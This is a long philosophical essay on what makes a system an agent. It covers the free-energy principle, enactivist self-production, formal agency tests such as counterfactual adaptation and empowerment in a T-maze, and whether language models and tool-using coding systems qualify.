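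A candle flame shows what the stricter definition adds. The flame's heat melts wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the wax vapour burns and gives off more heat. These processes form a loop, and the flame goes out if the loop stops. But the flame burns the wick and never makes a new one, so it lacks constraint closure.

The ability to restart is a less decisive test than Nave suggests. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos at about −196 °C, which almost stops their metabolism, and some of these embryos develop into healthy children years later. They stop and restart, much as the robot does. Nave could reply that the cold also prevents decay, and that a warm embryo has to keep rebuilding itself. That is true, but it makes repair more important than fragility, because a robot's parts also wear out, only more slowly, and the robot cannot make new ones.

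Frozen embryos also weaken another of Nave's arguments. She says in the interview that building an organism is almost impossible because its parts depend on one another, so an engineer couldn't add them one at a time. But if a living structure can stay intact while almost nothing happens in it, a sufficiently skilled engineer might assemble one in the cold and then warm it up, though nobody can do this today. Nave presents her argument as a conceptual analysis that needs no experimental confirmation, but whether it is right depends partly on chemistry.

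### Surviving by changing

Nave developed her thesis into a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). In it, she disputes the idea that a living system must keep showing "the same 'most likely' pattern of activity over time", as Penguin Random House's description puts it. Nave argues that organisms survive by changing as well as by staying the same. They replace the matter they are made of, and they change what they can do in ways that nobody could have listed beforehand. The philosopher Matteo Colombo, who reviewed the book in 2025, had already criticised the free-energy principle as an account of how living things are organised, in 2018 work with Cory Wright.

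One of Nave's examples is a fish species that normally develops full eyes near the surface. In cave water, hidden mutations that favour the loss of eyes take visible effect in some of the fish. The mutations had made no visible difference before, but they prepared part of the population for life in the dark. This is good evidence that variation can be useful before anyone can say what it is for. But it concerns a population over generations, and each fish still has to keep its blood chemistry within limits. Nave accepts that organisms must keep some things stable to change others, and that active inference is useful for describing how they do so, but she objects to treating stability as the whole of life.

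The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson is best known for arguing that a machine serves the purposes of its makers and users, whereas an organism works to keep itself going. In a passage quoted by the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, he also compares an organism to a stream. A stream keeps its form only because water keeps flowing through it, but a machine can be switched off and remain as it is. The comparison also lends Friston some support, since Nicholson stresses "the stability of form" as well as the exchange of matter. A stream is also not an agent, so constant flow cannot be enough for agency.

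In 2022 Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued that enactivism and the free-energy principle conflict. Bogotá reports in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* that they think attempts to combine the two tend to rest on misunderstandings of enactivist ideas. One of their main arguments, as Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) describe it in *The Problem of Meaning*, is that any system that always returns to its steady state soon loses all trace of its history, while an organism's history changes what it can do next, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or a person learns to use a tool. For Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, an organism adapts when it reorganises itself in this way to avoid a danger that its old organisation could not have survived.

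Bogotá answers that the path version of the principle does not need a steady state. That removes one premise of the argument but does not resolve the difficulty with new structures.

Kiverstein and colleagues offer another reply. An agent that minimizes expected free energy has to balance pursuing what it prefers against exploring, which temporarily increases its uncertainty. They argue that only a metastable system, one that moves between temporary patterns without settling into any of them, can keep this balance. The agent's behaviour would then depend on its history. But Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer are concerned with changes in which patterns are available, and a system can move among its existing patterns forever without producing such changes.

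Kiverstein and colleagues also point out that models simplify, and they treat the steady state and the Markov blanket as deliberate distortions that an organism can violate for a while and still fit on average. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the principle just because no organism is literally in a steady state, but it works poorly for growth or learning, because averaging over the changes leaves out what a theory of growth has to explain.

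### Telling a bacterium from a pebble

Van Es and Kirchhoff work with the free-energy principle but worry that it identifies nothing specific to life. Their test case is a pebble, which has a boundary and keeps its typical states for a very long time. Pressure and heat act on its surface, and its mass alters the flow of water around it, so it has sensory and active states in Friston's sense. An observer can therefore describe the pebble as inferring the state of the river.

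They consider several ways to exclude the pebble. A plant has to exchange energy with its surroundings to stay as it is, and a pebble does not, but some non-living systems also need a constant supply of energy. Another option is to measure how much a thing's internal states vary. A single pebble's states vary very little, but a shingle beach contains a huge number of pebbles that respond differently to waves and heat, and the states of a large enough beach might vary as much as those of a bacterium.

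Closure works better as a test of autonomy. Van Es and Kirchhoff chart four things that shape a pebble: the river's flow, the pebble's movement, other hard stones, and wear from collisions. The flow moves the pebble, which wears down as it hits the other stones. But neither the movement nor the wear keeps the river flowing or supplies more stones, so there is no closed loop and the pebble is not autonomous.

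They then try to express closure in Friston's terms. They give each process its own Markov blanket and put a larger blanket around the whole network. If metabolism enables the membrane, its active states largely determine the membrane's sensory states, which are therefore unsurprising given what metabolism is doing. In a closed network, every process receives this kind of support from at least one other.

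Van Es and Kirchhoff acknowledge that the translation is incomplete. A shingle beach also consists of things with blankets inside a larger blanket. Two systems that strongly influence each other may be damaging each other, and the mathematics of coupling does not distinguish this from support. Their proposal also implies that if one process stops, the processes that depend on it receive very surprising inputs and should fail too, until the whole network collapses. Real organisms can often lose one process and compensate with another. They therefore call their proposal a proof of concept and say that it captures only a limited version of autonomy.

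One of their own examples suggests a further problem. In an egg-and-spoon race, the runner keeps the forces on the egg within narrow limits, so the egg's sensory states remain unsurprising. But the runner only protects the egg, while a cell has to make its membrane, and low surprise alone does not distinguish protecting something from making it.

If someone solved these problems and added closure to the principle as an extra condition, the principle would still apply to both pebbles and bacteria, and closure would tell them apart. Free energy would play no part in the distinction, since a biologist could draw the chart of the pebble without calculating any probabilities. The principle would be general in the way that Newton's laws are. Those laws apply equally to a bird and a thrown stone, and an account of flight has to be consistent with them, but they don't distinguish the flying bird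 from the stone.

### Does an agent have to make itself?

The critics' weak point is the link between self-production and agency. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that artificial "agents" only mimic agency, because people give an algorithm both its goal and the world in which it pursues that goal, whereas an organism produces itself and so can set its own goals. This is a real difference between a bacterium and most programs, but Jaeger's conclusion needs a further argument that only something that produces itself can have its own goals.

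The argument about an endless series of observers shows that some goals must exist that no observer assigned. It does not explain where those goals come from, and a system might conceivably acquire them by learning.

The fact that a cell will end without sugar also doesn't show that sugar is good for it. A fire will end without oxygen, but few people would say that oxygen is good for the fire. Enactivists can answer that a bacterium acts on its needs by detecting that the sugar is running out and swimming elsewhere, while a fire just goes out. This answer is reasonable, but it makes regulation essential to creating norms, and machines regulate too. The enactivist case therefore has to depend on regulation that keeps the system itself in existence.

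Even that combination excludes some behaviour that looks like a clear case of agency. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim hundreds of kilometres upriver, spawn and die. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's regulation to help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. A salmon dodging a bear meets this requirement, but its journey as a whole does not, because it uses up the salmon's body for the sake of its offspring. A defender could say that the agent is the salmon's lineage, but the individual fish is what finds its way up the river.

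The combination does not exclude every possible machine either. An automated factory could generate its own power and have robots that make replacements for every worn part, including their own. Its structure would then depend on its activity, as a cell's does, and it could fail in ways that mattered to its survival. Nobody has built such a factory, but if someone did, the critics would have to accept it as a candidate for agency or explain what else it lacked.

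### Habits in place of metabolism

Kiverstein and colleagues ask whether a robot could have goals of its own without rebuilding its body. Nearly anything a robot knows could be relevant to what it should do next, and it can't check everything. They call this the problem of meaning. An animal seldom faces it, because its needs make some things matter more than others. Engineers have found it very hard to build machines that produce themselves, so Kiverstein and colleagues take up Di Paolo's earlier suggestion to build robots that acquire habits.

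Drinking coffee every morning is a habit that maintains itself. Each cup strengthens the patterns of brain activity and movement that lead to the next one, which gives the habit its own form of closure. The habit is also precarious because it fades if the person stops, although the person would survive without it. A robot with such habits would have a reason to treat some situations as better than others, because some would help sustain its habits and others would disrupt them.

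Kiverstein and colleagues think the free-energy principle could provide the mathematics for this. They cite a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues (2020) in which a bacterium chose between running forward and tumbling to a new direction, based on expected free energy. It tumbled while it was still learning what tumbling did, and ran when it expected to reach more food. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that falling free energy indicates to the agent that things are going well, and rising free energy that they are going badly.

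The simulation is a good example of a system that adjusts its behaviour to its own progress, but it is a weaker model of habit. The preference for food was part of the model and did not develop from anything the bacterium had repeatedly done. Kiverstein and colleagues also do not describe any pattern of behaviour in it that would fade without practice. They acknowledge that researchers still have to build formal models of self-sustaining habits.

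It is also unclear whose norms habits create. For a smoker who wants to stop, another cigarette sustains the habit but is bad for the smoker. If norms came from single habits, the smoker could not be right to stop. Kiverstein and colleagues can avoid this problem, because they also say that situations matter for the stability and coherence of a whole set of habits. Smoking might then count as bad because it interferes with running, sleeping and other things the person regularly does. Engineers could test this idea by giving a robot many habits and watching whether, without being programmed to, it drops one that disrupts the others.

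## What would tell an agent from a feedback loop?

Writers on agency disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that a well-known AI textbook treats it as a simple agent, while *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) excludes it because it "merely reacts". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a more specific reason for excluding it, which is that a thermostat senses the effect of its own switching but can't revise how it responds. Each answer follows from a definition of agency, and agency can be defined to include or exclude the thermostat.

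The claim that a system is an agent must meet three requirements if it is to mean more than that the system contains feedback. It must exclude some systems, which the free-energy principle does not, since it covers candle flames. It must help to predict what the system will do in new conditions. And it must not depend wholly on how an observer chooses to describe the system. Some dependence is harmless. For example, whether Everest or Chimborazo is the highest mountain depends on whether height is measured from sea level or from the centre of the Earth, but a small hill is not the highest by either measure.

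Two heating controllers can serve as test cases: a thermostat set to 20 °C, and the planner that starts at half past five to warm a house from 17 to 20 °C by seven.

### Which description predicts better?

Under Dennett's intentional stance, the test is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps to predict what it does. It doesn't help with a thrown stone, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, report that Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the stance. They place it on a "knife edge", because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

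Their contrasting example is the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks a move by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. Even so, an engineer with the list and enough time could predict every move without mentioning a goal. Dennett argues that in such cases the engineer would miss a real pattern, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal.

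Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison of stances into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description consists of a goal, and it predicts that the system will usually take the best action toward it. If an observer gives both kinds equal weight at the start, then

P(agent) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions and D its probability under the device descriptions.

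The test used a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. In the agent descriptions, it had one of the balloons as a goal. The scores below are negative logarithms of A and D, so a lower score means a better description.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
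|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

On the straight path, the difference between the scores gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also works when the path is inefficient, as the detour to the blue balloon shows.

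On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. The device score was 64.5, and the agent score was 30.3 with a change of goal allowed and 92.1 without. The path therefore pointed to an agent only if the observer had allowed for a change of goal. The list of goals also matters. If it had included running in circles, the circling triangle might have counted as an agent.

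For the thermostat, the two descriptions predict the same switching. An observer who begins undecided will therefore stay undecided, however long the observation lasts.

The planner looks like an easier case, but a short formula also predicts when it will start:

start = deadline − (20 − temperature)/2 hours.

Knowing the goal is more useful for prediction than knowing the formula only when conditions change. Suppose someone leaves a window open, so the house warms by 1 °C an hour instead of 2, and the planner can measure this. An observer who knows the goal will predict that the planner starts at four o'clock, while the formula still gives half past five.

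Even here, a device description can match an agent description by including the planning program itself. Orseau and colleagues accept that if only the length of a description counts, describing an agent as a device never adds more than the length of such a program. They suggest also counting computing time, or adjusting the weights to the observer's knowledge and computing power. These changes make the test more realistic but also more dependent on the observer.

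### If actions had different effects

The open window suggests a more direct test. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might mistake a rock that happens to fit a pipe for an agent trying to block it, even though the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

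Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing right then succeeds with probability 0.3 and choosing left with probability 0.7, so a mouse that has learned how the ice behaves will choose left.

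The method can also separate ends from means. If an experimenter delivers the cheese wherever the mouse stands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues imagine a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat keeps switching the heater on and the room gets colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer adapts.

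A planner with a fixed model of its heater fails the test too, because it would call for still more heating as the house cooled. A planner that tests the heater every night and updates its model would find that the heater now cools the house and would leave it off. To pass, a planner must therefore learn what its actions do.

Planning may not be necessary either. When Ashby reversed a connection in his homeostat, the machine tried other settings until its magnets were stable again. It adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without comparing possible futures. The formal version of the test also requires the adaptation to disappear once the system's outputs affect nothing. The homeostat would probably fail this requirement, because its switches would keep stepping as long as a magnet stayed out of range.

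A bacterium might adapt less well than the homeostat. If swimming toward sugar began to lead to poison, its inherited responses might keep it swimming the same way until it died, and only its descendants could adapt. The agent would then be the bacterium together with its evolution, but Barandiaran and colleagues count the single cell as an agent.

This test comes closest to meeting the first two requirements, because it excludes rocks and thermostats and directly concerns behaviour in new conditions. Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a causal model, but they assume that agents respond optimally to changes and that only an agent's decisions adapt in the way the procedure detects. The proof shows how to find agents if such adaptation is what makes something an agent, which a sceptic would dispute.

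### When can a machine's states count as beliefs?

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start from a system's internal states instead of its behaviour. They define an interpretation as an assignment of a belief to each physical state. An interpretation is consistent if every input that moves the system to a new state also changes the belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

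Take a counter that goes up by one for each head in a series of coin tosses and down by one for each tail. An observer can interpret it as inferring which of two biased coins someone is tossing, one that gives heads two-thirds of the time or one that gives heads one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds on the first coin and each tail halves them. If the odds are even at a count of zero, then

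odds on the first coin = 2^count.

A count of 2 therefore represents odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. If the two coins instead give heads three-quarters and one-quarter of the time, each head triples the odds, and the same count represents a probability of 0.9. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the counter determines which is correct.

The beliefs can also be consistent but wrong, because the condition doesn't constrain the outside world. For example, there may be only one coin, and it may be fair. Friston's derivation does not allow for this as easily, because it defines a system's beliefs by how the system's surroundings actually behave.

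The condition does exclude some systems. If a machine with finitely many states can jump from any state to any other, whatever the input, its only consistent interpretations assign the same belief to every state. This holds however unlikely the jumps are, so even with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping, the machine can't be consistently interpreted as having beliefs that change with evidence. The condition is therefore too strict for physical systems, including brains, which are never completely free of noise. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference.

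A noiseless thermostat passes easily if an observer interprets "on" and "off" as beliefs about its latest reading.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals to the interpretation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker seeks rewards that depend on hidden states. Every output must now be the best action given the machine's current belief and some goal. Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with such an interpretation an agent.

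Their worked example is a machine that stores one number between 0 and 1. Each input changes the number as Bayes' rule would change the probability of a hidden state. The machine gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. A thermostat also compares a number with a threshold, but this threshold comes from the solution to a problem about collecting rewards over an unlimited future. The rewards exist only in the observer's interpretation, and the machine never receives them. A thermostat also qualifies as an agent if the observer chooses a goal for which heating a cold room is the best action.

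This rules out little if an observer may freely choose both the goal and the imagined environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that every system then has a description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be a trivial one. The paper also identifies the systems whose behaviour a goal fully specifies, meaning that any other behaviour would serve the goal less well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that these are exactly the deterministic systems. So a goal can fully specify the behaviour of a rock that always does nothing, but not that of a machine that tosses a coin to choose between two actions, because if tossing the coin is best, always taking one of the two actions is just as good.

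A limited memory can change this. Suppose a driver wants the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Any fixed rule fails, since the driver will take either the first exit or neither. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time.

McGregor and colleagues don't regard the breadth of their result as a failure. They study "as-if" agency and leave open whether a true agent needs something more, but they question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle. Their argument also applies to the reversed heater. A complete account of a system's behaviour covers every possible sequence of inputs, including the unusual one produced by a heater that cools the room. An observer can therefore describe the learning planner either as changing its behaviour in response to the reversal or as following one fixed rule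 all along.

### How much does the observer's frame decide?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but count adapting to inputs as a separate fourth condition. They argue that each condition holds or fails only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices about how to describe the system.

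Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. For example, a model of someone walking with a stick can count the stick as part of the walker or as part of the surroundings. An observer can also say that a broken thermostat whose output is stuck at 20 has the goal of setting the room to 20. More generally, a goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour.

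This is a philosophical argument, and Abel and colleagues say they have not proved it formally. It does not fully support their claim that these choices are arbitrary, because two possible descriptions need not be equally good. "It keeps the room at whatever temperature the owner selects" is true of a working thermostat but false of the broken one, as the owner would discover by turning the dial to 18. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing frames, but leave comparing such principles to later research.

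One can also look for differences that remain under many reasonable descriptions of the systems. If the heater starts cooling the house, the thermostat keeps using it, while the learning planner stops. Observers will find this difference even if they describe both systems as fixed rules or draw the planner's boundary to include its sensors, though whether to call it "agency" is partly a matter of choice.

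### Measuring control in a T-maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, propose a measure of agency for AI systems in *Active Inference* (2026). They require an agent's actions to come from its own beliefs and desires (intentionality), to follow from its model of the world (rationality), and to be traceable to these causes (explainability). An active-inference program stores its beliefs and preferences as explicit probabilities that an engineer can find, whereas nobody can find any in a steam-engine governor.

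They write that if such a program behaves unexpectedly, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or assumptions and not in how it makes decisions, so by their criterion no behaviour could count as a failure of rationality. Gardner and Baulin, who both work at the Active Inference Institute, warn more broadly in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) that describing systems as literally performing inference can confuse a model with the system it describes.

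The measure itself is empowerment, the most information that a system's actions can carry to its later observations:

empowerment = max I(A; O).

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; O), the mutual information between an action A and the next observation O, over every possible way of choosing among the actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. If each action always leads to its own distinct observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

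Wilson and colleagues apply it to a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, assigned at random. The agent gets two moves, and can go left, right, or down to a cue that shows which arm has the cheese. The arms are traps, so an agent that enters one gets the same observation whatever it does next.

| Situation | What the actions lead to | Empowerment | Level of agency |
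|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right: cheese or a shock, with even odds. Down: one of two signs | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | Intermediate |
| In an arm | Every action: the same observation again | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | Low |
| After reading the cue | One arm: cheese. The other: a shock. Down: the same sign again | log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits | High |

At the start, going left and going right have the same range of results, so they count as a single action. Reading the cue makes them two distinct actions.

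The agent prefers cheese and plans only one move ahead, so it can't work out that the cue will lead it to the cheese. It goes to the cue anyway, because the cue resolves one bit of uncertainty and expected free energy assigns value to resolving uncertainty. Its empowerment rises as a result, although it isn't programmed to seek empowerment. Wilson and colleagues take this as support for a general hypothesis that exploration increases control. The maze illustrates the hypothesis clearly, but it is a single case designed to have a useful cue and two traps.

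Used as a measure of agency, these figures describe the agent's situation more than the agent. The same program could receive all three labels in one small maze, with no change to its preferences or how it decides. Wilson and colleagues define empowerment as control "at a given location". They also set the agent's beliefs about the maze to match the real maze, so it expected as much control as it had. Any other program with the same beliefs would get the same figures, even if it moved at random.

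They could answer that empowerment depends on the agent when it is calculated from the agent's beliefs, which they call subjective empowerment. An agent that didn't understand the cue would still expect even odds from both arms after reading it, and would score 1 bit instead of 1.585. This does measure something about the agent, but mistaken beliefs can also raise the score. An agent stuck in an arm would score 1.585 bits if it wrongly expected a different result from each action, even though it had no control at all.

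The figures in the table are for potential empowerment, which assumes that the agent is free to choose any action. Actual empowerment covers only the actions the agent would choose, given its preferences. Wilson and colleagues remark that an agent that loves cheese would always have an actual empowerment of 0, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. Its actions carry no information because they are certain in advance.

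On this version, an agent that reliably finds the cheese scores the same as one stuck in a trap. If an agent chose at random after reading the cue, its choices would carry the full 1.585 bits. The theorem about deterministic systems extends this result beyond the maze. If a goal fully specifies a system's behaviour, the system has only one action available in any situation, so its actual empowerment is always 0.

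Wilson and colleagues set actual empowerment aside as too narrow for their hypothesis, though they still think it useful for comparing agents. They say the ideal would be "true empowerment", which is what an agent can actually do, but that they lack a working definition of it.

The measure doesn't distinguish the two heating controllers either. If switching the heater on and off leads to different readings, a thermostat has a potential empowerment of 1 bit, the maximum for any system with two actions, so it would count as highly agential by the standard in the table. The planner has the same switch and gets the same score. If someone unplugs the heater, both scores drop to 0.

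The figures also depend on how a researcher codes the observations. In the T-maze supplied with pymdp, a software package for active inference, each observation combines the agent's position, its reward and the cue, which gives 24 combinations. Each action then leads to a distinct set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start and reading the cue cannot increase it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, here the cheese and the shock. That would restore the increase, but researchers would then have to know the agent's preferences before measuring its agency.

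They nevertheless draw conclusions for governance, arguing that only physical constraints work on systems with no empowerment, while highly empowered systems need controls that work through their preferences and models of the world. But locking both arms of the maze would reduce even the most sophisticated agent's empowerment to 0 bits. Because a physical constraint can change the empowerment score, the score is a poor guide to whether such constraints will work.

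We might learn more about an agent from where it goes than from the control it has on arrival. An agent that makes its first move at random enters an arm two times out of three, so its potential empowerment after that move averages 0.53 bits. The curious agent always reaches 1.585 bits. Both are in the same maze, so the difference comes from the agents. A program with a fixed instruction to go down first would also reach 1.585 bits, but an experimenter could distinguish it from the curious agent by moving the cue and giving both programs the new layout. The curious agent would go to the cue, while the fixed program would still go down.

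## Are today's AI systems agents by these standards?

The term "AI" covers systems that differ in the ways that tests of agency examine. A base language model predicts text. Reinforcement learning changes such a model so that its outputs score well with a grader. A tool-using system runs the model repeatedly and lets it open files, start programs and read the results. A conclusion about the base model may not hold for the tool-using system, even if one company sells both under the same name.

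### From predicting text to doing a job

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates the training with the words "Elephants don't play", which are followed by "chess" in the training text. An untrained model might give "purple" the highest probability. An algorithm measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer and changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

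The usual measure of a language model's error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is the same formula as Friston's surprise, so training lowers average surprise, much as the free-energy principle describes. But the training algorithm makes the changes that lower it, and training stops before anyone uses the model. The finished model computes probabilities without changing its parameters, however surprising the next text is.

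In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-using system as a language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls the tools and keeps the records. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows events on the wrong day. The model outputs a request for a file, and the harness fetches it. The model then generates a proposed change, and the harness runs the tests and returns the error messages. This continues until the tests pass, without anyone directing each step. As of late 2026, such systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person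 a day or more.

The same textbook defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses this feedback to adapt how it acts. A tool-using system meets that definition, as would Ashby's homeostat, but a thermostat does not because it never changes the rule it follows.

### Is generative AI still passive?

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues compare generative AI with living things as active inference describes them. Both rely on generative models but acquire and use them differently. An animal has to predict and control how its actions change what it senses. Each action tests its model, because the world may not respond as predicted. Pezzulo and colleagues think this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and they describe the models that AI systems learn from stored data as passive.

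*Shared worlds, shared minds* makes the same contrast and adds that even seeing involves action, since an eye movement usually comes before each new view. *Predictive Minds*, from 2023, treats the gap as smaller. It concludes that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects, and it gives reasons to expect that they would soon have one.

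The charge that AI systems are passive is correct for base models, whose predictions don't affect the text they learn from. When a base model generates text, it reads its own earlier output but receives no outside feedback that could contradict it. If the model writes that a file has 40 lines, it bases its next prediction on that claim even if the file doesn't exist.

Reinforcement learning weakens the charge, because the model's outputs now have consequences that change the model. How much the model learns about the world this way depends on how its outputs are graded. Running the code it writes tests whether the code works, but a person's rating of an answer's tone reflects only what that person likes.

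For tool-using systems, the charge no longer holds in its original form. In the calendar example, the model may first attribute the error to time zones and propose a change on that assumption. When the tests still fail, it looks at leap years instead. The system has intervened and revised its account of the program because of the result. Pezzulo and colleagues said passive models lack this kind of test, although here it is limited to files and commands.

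Some of the contrast remains. The model acquired most of its knowledge from stored text before it acted, whereas Pezzulo and colleagues would have AI learn by acting before, or instead of, learning from text. The model's parameters also usually stay fixed while it works, so it retains what it discovers only in text it can reread. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. A coding system can use its notes to act on what it learned earlier, but it loses that learning if someone deletes them.

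The gap is widest for actions that need a body. De Vries says language-model systems match or exceed experts at writing code, but thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the humanoid robots that won the RoboCup football final in 2025. Testing a program takes seconds and a failed test does no damage, but a robot that tests its model of balance may fall over.

Tool-using systems also do well on the test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If an editing command began to corrupt files, the system could see the damage when it reopened a file and switch to another command. It can do this only when the damage shows up in something it reads.

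*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) makes a finer distinction between reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour, and explains intentional behaviour as planning toward an intended end. Its examples include the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs, and a simulation of the neurons that play Pong. A coding system that divides a day's work into steps and puts them in order behaves intentionally in this sense, but a base model that continues a sentence does not.

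*Predictive Minds* also says that closing the loop could create a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. A coding system does change the world by revising code until its tests pass. But it could reduce prediction error just as well by writing code that fails and predicting the failure. To explain why it aims for success, an analyst has to write success into the model as something the system "expects", as with the thermostat's 20 °C. The closed loop therefore makes the system more like an agent, but it doesn't show that prediction error drives the system.

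### Building an agent on active inference

Engineers can also put active inference into a system deliberately. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, apply it to a common problem: a user leaves something out of a request, and the system can either guess or spend effort finding out. Their system keeps explicit probabilities for what the user might mean and chooses its next step by expected free energy. In the simplest case, it should ask a question only if

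expected information > λ × cost,

where λ sets how much information a unit of cost has to buy.

Suppose a user asks for "the usual date format" in a project that contains four formats, all equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Asking whether the year comes first might split the four into two pairs, which gives 1 bit. Asking about one particular format gives 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is usually no. If λ is 0.02 bits per token, a 30-token question must provide at least 0.6 bits, so either question is worth asking, and the one about the year is better. At 60 tokens the threshold is 1.2 bits, and the system should guess. Dutta and colleagues also give a version that counts information only if it would improve the final action, so no question is worth asking if the user would accept any of the four formats.

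One study tested seven leading language models on games of Twenty Questions with 25 to 300 candidates and compared them with the best possible questioning strategy. The game is useful because the remaining uncertainty can be calculated exactly after every answer. A system that stores its beliefs about the user as numbers in a known place has an advantage over a plain language model, because an engineer can read and correct those beliefs.

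But Dutta and colleagues call active inference "a design principle" and do not present it as a new kind of agency. They say it does not differ categorically from reinforcement learning, since a reinforcement learner can also receive a bonus for gathering information. Two systems could therefore ask the same question for the same reason, even if only one of them is programmed to use free energy.

*The Missing Reward* (2025) is more ambitious. It proposes using a language model as the world model inside an active-inference decision-maker, and argues that minimizing free energy would supply intrinsic motivation and remove the need to keep engineering rewards. This mostly replaces the problem of specifying rewards with that of specifying preferences, since someone still has to write the preferences into expected free energy or arrange for the system to learn them. If every outcome is equally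 preferred, Dutta and colleagues' rule chooses only the most informative question and gives the system no reason to fix the calendar.

*The Problem of Meaning* is more sympathetic to the idea that minimizing expected free energy could be an artificial agent's own norm, but it raises the good objection that such a system might be a model of autonomy without being autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Some simulations do what they simulate and others don't: a simulated calculator really adds numbers, while a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Planning seems closer to the calculator, since a coding system's plan leads to changes in real files. Keeping oneself alive seems closer to the storm, because a variable labelled "energy" can fall to zero without anything going hungry.

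### Levin on where AI belongs

In 2024, Levin wrote in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* that it is "premature to make claims about where any given AI fits" on the spectrum of minds, because nobody has a good account of what true intelligence requires. He called the AI systems of the time "meager" and thought that arguments about them distracted from stranger cases, such as cyborgs and cells. He also suggested that people resist the idea of a continuum of minds because they fear their own will seem worth less. That fear may explain why some people reject the continuum, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

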